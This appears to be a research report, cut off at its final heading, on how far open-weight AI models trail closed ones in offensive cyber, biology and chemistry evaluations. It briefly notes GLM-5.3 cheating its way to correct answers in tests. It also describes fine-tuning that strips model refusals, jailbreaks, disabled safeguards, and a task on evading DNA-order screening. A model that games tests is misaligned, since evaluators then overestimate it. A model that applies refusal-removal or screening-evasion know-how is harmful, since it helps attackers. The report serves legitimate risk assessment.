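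K3 completed the range about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April. That gap may understate the lag, because K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and its average run ended 15 steps short of the goal. A model that completed the attack in most attempts would be performing at a higher level. Ten runs also give only a rough idea of reliability, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

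UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has told it to and given it initial access. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders or alarms and its designers built in a route to the goal.

The simulated network's lack of alarms matters especially for cheap, unreliable models, because an attacker can keep trying after a failure. A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On a monitored network, a failed run might alert the defenders before a later one succeeded.

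### Tests by Irregular

*CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security research firm Irregular, also tests whether models can carry out long attacks. In each scenario, the model must plan an attack, link many dependent stages and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular also has a set of shorter exercises, Atomic Tasks, and a harder test, *FrontierCyber*, which uses real phones, databases, networks and hosted software. In *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, and the targets keep their normal defences.

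GLM-5.2 was strongest on the short exercises. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved three Atomic Tasks that required multi-step exploitation and a change of approach after early failures. It completed none of the long scenarios or the challenges on real systems. It often finished reconnaissance or an early stage of an attack but failed to build on it.

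Irregular placed the open-weight model's overall ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI had already chosen Opus 4.6 as its nearest equivalent. All three closed models were more reliable and did better on the long scenarios. AISI found the same pattern using different tests.

Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records the first CyScenarioBench solve by an open-weight model. At the end of 2025, every model with published results had scored zero. Closed models recorded their first solves in early 2026, roughly four to six months before K3. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show that the closed frontier was much further ahead by September.

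| Model | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | No solves | No solves |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | First open-weight solve | No solves |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% average success | 14% Easy, 15% Medium, 17% Hard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% average success | 63% Easy, 30% Medium, 39% Hard |

Neither OpenAI model solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so Irregular's difficulty ratings evidently don't always match how hard the challenges are for a model.

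Irregular's most recent open-weight result is for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the developer had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

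This figure isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the table, because counting a scenario as solved after one success in several attempts is more generous than averaging over all attempts. If the 13 scenarios are the CyScenarioBench set, GLM-5.3's average success rate is at most 3/13 (23%) and probably lower. That would put it behind GPT-5.6 Sol and far behind Astra.

GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. Evaluators who miss such shortcuts will overestimate the model's skill.

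### Epoch AI's cyber index

Each of these tests covers a different part of hacking, and few models have results for all of them. Epoch AI combines such results in its Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give these scores for October 2026 and warn that some are based on only a few tests.

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
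|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 171. GLM-5.3 falls between the closed models of March and April, and Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

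Epoch AI's estimate is longer than the four to five months AISI measured on short tasks because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, about two months after GLM-5.3 was released. Counting from the model's release would have given about four to five months as well. The longer figure is still useful because it measures how far the models an attacker could download in October trailed the frontier.

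The 11-point gap between GLM-5.3 and the leaders is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of task length comes from the general index and may not hold for the cyber index.

The index also shows no sign that open-weight developers caught up quickly after the April jump. Four months after Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 still scored five points lower, and within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, Astra raised the frontier score by another six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, may have narrowed the gap since. Early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at some of this work.

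### What a model six months behind can do

Whether an open-weight model is dangerous depends on how its capabilities compare with its targets' defences. A model half a year behind the frontier can still break widely used software.

Epoch AI demonstrated this with Firefox in October 2026. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code of its security fixes shortly before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information available when each version was released and asked it to attack that version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting the attacker's web page would have been enough to expose the files on a user's computer.

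Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12. They reported the most important unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The $1,000 figure understates what a newcomer would have to spend. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 in model fees, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Only around $6,000 of that went on the six final attacks. But most of the total is a one-time cost, so a group with a working setup could attack each new release for roughly $1,000.

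The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 there too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This score isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI counted browser releases, each of which can contain several fixes for the model to choose from. The attacks also differed, as Anthropic's exploits ran code of the attacker's choice, while Epoch AI's read files. Together, the experiments show that an ability Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations in April was, to a useful degree, available for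 download by August.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached much the same conclusion a month before the Firefox report. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has an interest in presenting a free rival as dangerous, but the Firefox test supports the finding.

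People who accept these results disagree about how much harm will follow. Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He considered GLM-5.3 an equivalent model and saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its weights came out. He thought people who had predicted severe damage from open-weight models had made a testable claim and were probably wrong.

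A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word for that. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

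Lambert's argument depends partly on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview, but it scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. A quiet first month is also weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take months to discover a break-in. The October disclosures don't prove him wrong either, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and every flaw they find and fix adds to the count. A record of actual attacks and the models used in them would be better evidence.

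### Zero Energy

By late 2026 The Last Ones had become too easy for the best closed models, and AISI had built a series of harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

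GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, less than AISI paid for an Opus run on the much easier range.

These results overstate what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. Again, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, all 23 completed runs succeeded, and no open-weight model has come close to that reliability on The Last Ones.

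AISI's results for Zero Energy cover only the three OpenAI models, so there is no open-weight result yet. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models later. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which suggests that GLM-5.3 would too, since Sol appears stronger on Irregular's long scenarios. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

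## How far behind are they in biology and chemistry?

In biology, the best open-weight models score close to closed ones on questions about ordinary laboratory work. They trail by more on rare specialist knowledge, and probably on the hardest agent tasks. Estimates of the lag range from about one month to at least seven, depending on the test, so the published results don't support a single figure. There is even less evidence on chemistry, too little to estimate a lag.

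### The main biology tests

Most of the comparable results come from four question sets by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments, often from images | 322 | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 100 | 31% |
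| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory methods | 200 | 33% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 96 | 14% |

The virologists who took VCT could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas. For the other three tests, the table gives a score that SecureBio says is higher than a typical expert's.

Each question in VCT, HPCT and MBCT lists several statements, usually four to ten, and the model has to select every correct one and no incorrect ones. A question with four statements has 15 possible answers and one with ten has 1,023, so guesses are rarely right. This strict format partly explains why experts score so low.

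The format also magnifies small differences between models. If a model judged each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 48% of seven-statement questions right (0.9^7). At 93% per statement, it would get 60% right. A 12-point gap on one of these tests can therefore come from a three-point difference in accuracy on single statements.

In WCB, by contrast, the model writes a free-form answer about a research scenario, and graders check it against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

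Developers also use two public collections of questions, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). LAB-Bench covers practical research skills such as interpreting figures. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes one part, ProtocolQA, as 108 questions, each built around a laboratory procedure with a single planted error. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in biology and 408 in chemistry, about knowledge that someone might need on the way to building a weapon. Its makers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish.

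Neither collection is much use for measuring the gap today. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found both largely saturated, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026). A test is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Public tests may also be contaminated, meaning that models saw the questions in training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that models can solve some genetic-sequence tests by using simple features such as sequence length, without understanding the biology.

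SecureBio's tests still separate strong models from weaker ones, but scoring higher than the experts is no longer remarkable. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT in 2025, about twice the expert average, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the model outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Not all closed models score well. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, scored only 29% on VCT in January 2026. The useful comparison is between open-weight models and the strongest closed models.

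### Scores on laboratory questions

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 alongside leading closed and open-weight models. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the tests. GPT-5.5 beat every open-weight model on all four question sets. The only models that beat it on any set were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had refused a substantial share of the questions.

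Stronger open-weight models have come out since. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores for 13 of them, including the company's own Beam. Reflection AI did not test any closed models, but SecureBio had published results for GPT-5.5 and, in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for GPT-5.5's successor, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June. The two sets of results allow a rough comparison.

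| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | about 60% |
| HPCT | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% | – |
| WCB | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 68% |

VCT is missing from the table because Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions from a newer version of the test, while SecureBio's main results cover the full set, including images. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models on the text questions with 56.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full set and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. GLM-5.2's higher score doesn't establish that it is better at virology, because the score doesn't cover questions with images.

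The other rows need some caution too. Reflection AI used a version of HPCT dated July 2026, so its questions may differ from those GPT-5.5 answered in April. For WCB, it had three open-weight models grade the answers by majority vote, and a different grader might be stricter or more lenient. The tests are also short, and with 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, more than the difference between Beam and GPT-5.5 on HPCT.

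Even so, the results for routine methods and rare knowledge differ so much that chance is an unlikely explanation. On MBCT, Kimi K3 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 and almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published K3's weights three months after GPT-5.5 came out and one month after Sol's limited release. Counted the usual way, the lag on this test is one to three months.

On WCB, K3 trailed Sol by 20 points. It may not have caught up with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 56.2% on the rest. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would give it 47% overall (0.562 × 0.84), about the same as K3. Even this assumption, the least favourable to GPT-5.2, puts K3 at least seven months behind.

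Open-weight models might be better at routine methods because many textbooks, manuals and papers describe them, while only a few sources cover the knowledge that WCB tests. A larger or better-trained model may retain more of that rare material. These scores can't confirm this explanation, but it would also account for why OpenAI's newest model, Sol, scored about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, the biggest improvement SecureBio found on any of its question sets.

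That comparison implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio measured 53.2% in April on a pre-release version. K3 therefore trails GPT-5.5 by between 5 and 11 points.

Refusals also make the MBCT lag less certain. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, refused more than half of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If it would have done equally well on the rest, closed models reached GPT-5.5's level 14 months before K3's weights came out. But the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier, and nobody outside Anthropic can check.

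An older comparison also found a small gap on laboratory questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up at the bench rather than from papers. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

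### Agent tasks

The clearest published comparison of open-weight and closed models on biological agent tasks comes from Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*. The benchmark has three tasks, all of which a model can complete with code and ordinary research software:

- Fragment Design: divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together.
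- Screening Evasion: disguise a sequence so that the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders would miss it.
- Liquid Handling Robot: write a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

The first and third are routine in legitimate research. The second has a more obvious connection to misuse, and the researchers withheld its prompt.

Each model attempted each task ten times and could earn partial credit. The averages below leave out refusals.

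| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best closed model for this comparison because it refused nothing. It beat both open-weight models on every task by 18 to 43 points, a much larger gap than on laboratory questions.

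The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out eight months before Kimi K2.5, is less one-sided. K2.5 did somewhat better on Screening Evasion. It also scored higher on the robot task, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of a difference. It scored 21 points lower on Fragment Design, so it was more than eight months behind in that skill.

The human scores are a poor guide to what experts can do, because the tasks were set in the format that suits the models best. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with at least two years of Python experience and gave them up to five hours per task. The researchers acknowledge that a biologist would normally do this work with dedicated design software or by hand, and that several participants lost marks through coding errors.

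The researchers also tested OpenAI's closed model o4-mini-high on the robot task in a real laboratory. A person passed it any error messages and photographs of the robot, and the model wrote and corrected the programs. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, apparently because it received error messages until its program ran. A moderate score in simulation may therefore understate what a model can do when someone in the laboratory reports problems to it, and there is no obvious reason this would apply only to closed models.

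By November the open-weight models had largely caught up on Fragment Design. Reflection AI ran it on ten sequences, three times each, and gave no partial credit. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T passed every time, and 11 of the 13 models solved each sequence at least once. The task is now too easy to show whether a gap remains.

Screening Evasion is still hard for open-weight models. Kimi K3 had the highest average among them, 46%. The best result SecureBio had recorded came from a special version of GPT-5.6 Sol from which OpenAI had removed the external filters and trained refusals. On the large majority of attempts, this version found a known method that defeats one commercial screening system, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The standard version of Sol refused the task.

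The two results use different scoring, so the gap between K3 and Sol is uncertain. Sol was reliable, though, unlike every open-weight model in Reflection AI's test. Beam averaged 28%, or 52% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts on each sequence.

In cyber, an attacker can overcome that kind of inconsistency by trying repeatedly, because a successful attack is immediately obvious. But a person with three biological designs may be unable to tell which one is good without an expert or a laboratory. Reliability therefore matters more in biology, and an average score is closer to what an inexperienced user would get.

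### Estimating a lag for biology

These results imply that open-weight models lag by one to three months on routine laboratory questions and by at least seven months on rare knowledge. They also imply a lag of more than eight months on one agent task in early 2026, which had become too small to measure by the end of the year. An average of these lags would mostly reflect how many tests of each kind someone had chosen to include.

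No government institute has published an estimate of the lag in biology comparable to those for cyber. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber, although AISI has private question sets in biology and chemistry. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has separate chapters on overall capability and on cyber, but none on biology.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on both cyber and biology tasks and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. "A few months" is consistent with most of the figures above, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead of open-weight ones. That matches Epoch AI's May estimate for general capability, and if SecureBio's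 figure also describes general capability, it is not independent evidence about biology.

The estimate of the cyber gap is better supported, but it is not a reliable guide to the gap in biology because the models rank differently in the two fields. GLM-5.3 had the best open-weight result on Irregular's long cyber scenarios, but it scored only 37.5% on WCB, ten points below Kimi K3 and slightly below Beam. An open-weight developer can specialise in hacking without making its model equally strong in biology.

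A better estimate may soon be possible. SecureBio has launched a public dashboard that scores models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, all run with identical settings. Its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's general index. Someone could apply Epoch AI's day-by-day counting rule to it to estimate the lag with a margin of error. The launch announcement doesn't include such an estimate. Even a good index would hide the difference between routine and rare knowledge, so it would be worth reporting the two separately.

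### Uplift trials

Uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people do a task, are more direct evidence than question scores because a person can get a correct answer from a model and still be unable to use it. AISI's trial found that frontier models helped novices write feasible virology protocols. Another trial, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found a 4.16-fold improvement for novices on biology tasks done at a computer.

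Developers have also run such trials on open-weight models. Meta tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 and reported no significant gain over internet access alone. The most recent trial is Reflection AI's, which compared a pre-launch version of Beam with Kimi K3.

Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and 20% of the final score depended on how far the plan progressed correctly from one stage to the next.

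The average score was 6.6 for Kimi K3 users and 0.4 for Beam users. Eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, and without that person the K3 average would have been roughly 1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help with building a biological weapon. The scores of zero support part of this, since a model can't have helped much if its user's plan met none of the criteria. But everyone in the trial had a model, so we can't tell how the participant who scored 56 would have done without one. The highest scores also matter more than the median. If one novice in ten can get more than halfway to a sound plan, that is a serious result even if the other nine fail, and a group of ten is far too small to establish whether the true proportion is one in ten or one in a hundred.

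The trial doesn't show that K3 knows more than Beam either. Beam scored slightly higher on both HPCT and the text questions from VCT. The K3 group's advantage may have come from chance, or from K3 being much less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

None of these trials compares groups using an open-weight model, a closed model and no AI, which would measure the gap in the help people actually receive. For now, the best argument is indirect. AISI's trial used closed models from 2025 or earlier, and today's open-weight models do better on laboratory questions than the closed models of that time. GLM-5.2 scored 2.7 times the expert average on VCT's text questions, while o3 had scored about twice the average on the original test. If question scores are a fair guide to usefulness, a novice with a good open-weight model should now get at least as much help as AISI's participants did.

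To get useful help from a model, a novice has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and describe problems accurately, and no question set tests how well a model helps someone who can't. Reflection AI's participants made almost no progress with a model that answers 60% of HPCT questions correctly. Their task was much harder than writing a single protocol, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model gives dangerous help. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

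### Chemistry

WMDP's chemistry section is the main public test of hazardous chemical knowledge. Its 408 four-option questions cover general chemistry and how to make, purify and handle dangerous substances. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every model tested scored above the expert baseline of 43.3%.

The 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on this section. GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 at 77.5% and Kimi K3 at 77.0%. These three are effectively tied, because a score based on 408 questions has a standard error of about two points. Beam scored much lower, at 62.4%.

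Guessing raises all of these figures, since random guesses score 25% on average. If a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives about 24% for the experts, 50% for Beam and 71% for GLM-5.3. By this simple estimate, GLM-5.3 knows nearly three times as many of the answers as the experts do, but the questions have been public since 2024, so it may have memorized some of them.

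Reflection AI's scoring method is another limitation. For each question, Reflection AI read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer, without letting the model reason or write anything. Models that normally work through a problem before answering may do worse this way than in ordinary use. The method also makes comparison with closed models difficult, because their developers often hide these probabilities from customers.

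Most developers treat chemistry as a small part of a larger biological assessment. Four of the five tests in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* cover biology, and one covers chemistry. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares four open-weight models, has a chapter on chemical and biological risks, but both skill areas it assesses are in biology. Of the tests it lists, only WMDP has a chemistry section.

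One reason is severity, which is also why OpenAI puts biological tests first. Unlike a chemical weapon, which harms only the people it reaches, a pathogen can spread from person to person. Biology also suits automated agent tests, because a program can check a DNA design without lab work. These developers report no chemical equivalent of ABC-Bench.

Reflection AI's results suggest that models that do well in either biology or chemistry often don't do well in the other. Beam came first of 13 on HPCT but scored nearly 16 points below the leader in chemistry. GLM-5.3 led in chemistry but shared ninth place on WCB. The scoring method might have hurt Beam more than GLM-5.3, so the contrast could be partly artificial, but a chemistry estimate based on biology scores would still be unsafe.

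AISI's private chemistry questions would be a better starting point, because their open-ended format rules out lucky guesses and developers can't train on them. Testing the leading open-weight models on those questions would give the first credible estimate of how far they lag in chemistry.

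## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss before releasing its weights?

Most of the comparisons so far tested open-weight models as their developers released them. An attacker can also remove a model's refusals and train it for a particular task. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, before publishing the weights on 5 August 2025. Even after these changes, the model was at best about as capable as o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. On most biology tests, it was also close to open-weight models that were already available. These results are good evidence that the release added little danger at the time, but weaker evidence that the model was safely below OpenAI's High level in biology, because the company has not published exactly where that level begins.

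### Two questions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the company investigated in addition to its usual tests:

- Could an adversary fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cyber?
- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. The question about High concerns the model's absolute capability, while the one about other open-weight models concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. OpenAI asked the marginal-risk question only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest.

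The default model had not reached High either, but that result is weak evidence about the risk of misuse, because a determined attacker would not use the model as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier release tests, including Meta's for Llama 3, for reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

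### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, which means training an open-weight model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous domain to estimate the worst case before release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

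That is a generous budget, in the same seven-figure range as the estimated cost of training the original model. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

OpenAI began both the biology and cyber versions by training the model not to refuse requests. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model stayed about as good at general science questions.

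For biology, the team continued the reinforcement learning and let the model use a web browser, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' results on biological risk tests. The training material included public question sets, expert data, and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. The team added those protocols because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors.

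For cyber, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, giving it a command line with standard security tools. The model could also search the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions. The team kept the professional-level tasks out of training so that they would be a fair test afterwards.

### Results in biology

OpenAI's main biology comparison used four tests:

- Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that comes mainly from working in the field.
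- Gryphon Free Response: long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
- ProtocolQA: the protocol-error questions from the previous section, but with written answers instead of multiple choice.
- TroubleshootingBench: 52 similar questions about unpublished protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories.

Only Gryphon Free Response asks about misuse directly. Wallace and colleagues report these scores:

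| | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, default | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| o3 (closed) | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
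| Expert baseline | 63% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

For every test except Gryphon Free Response, the baseline is the 80th-percentile score among the experts who took it. The default model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The other open-weight models also refused some of these questions, so OpenAI got their answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. It tested a version of o3 that it had trained not to refuse.

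An attacker could get most of the improvement without specialist biological data. Removing refusals raised the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5% but had little effect on the other three scores. Web browsing then added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge, 4.4 on Gryphon, 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. The additional biology training, which required the most expertise, added 0.3 to 4.6 points per test. This small gain suggests that the model did not have much hidden ability for such training to bring out.

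Several differences in the table are too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and within noise of the three other open-weight models on Gryphon Free Response. The 1.2-point gap with o3 on Tacit Knowledge, mentioned in the previous section, comes from their chart, while their text puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead, but neither difference would be meaningful. The 1.7-point gain on ProtocolQA from all the fine-tuning is also well within the margin of error for a test of 108 questions.

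o3's 11-point lead on ProtocolQA is the clearest difference between it and the fine-tuned model. Its lead of 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench is less certain, because the choice of 52 questions alone can shift a score by about six points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that, since every model answered the same questions. Wallace and colleagues found that both versions of gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on this test by a statistically significant margin.

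SecureBio's tests gave a less reassuring comparison with o3. These are the scores on three of them:

| | HPCT (work with pathogens) | MBCT (routine methods) | WCB (rare knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 53.6% | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| o3 (closed) | 49.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.1% | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6% | 44.3% | 43.1% |

OpenAI included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what R1 could do with web access. The fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged 50.1% on these three tests, effectively tying with o3 at 50.4%. SecureBio also ran agent tasks and had people probe the models by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found across all of this work that the fine-tuned model was less reliable and less thorough than o3.

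The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 47.9% on WCB, the same as Kimi K3 in the previous section, but this isn't evidence that the two models are equally knowledgeable. The test had 70 questions in 2025 and 96 in the later comparison, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss could search the web.

### Results in cyber

Fine-tuning made little difference in cyber. On the professional capture-the-flag tasks, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the default model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues mention some success when the models received hints, but OpenAI reports none even with hints.

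The changes that had helped in biology helped little in cyber. The default model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't use it in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach.

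Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying again. They modelled the chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts as

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that a model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way, so each extra attempt adds less. Fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws in private, but probably not against a monitored system.

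### Was the fine-tuned model below High?

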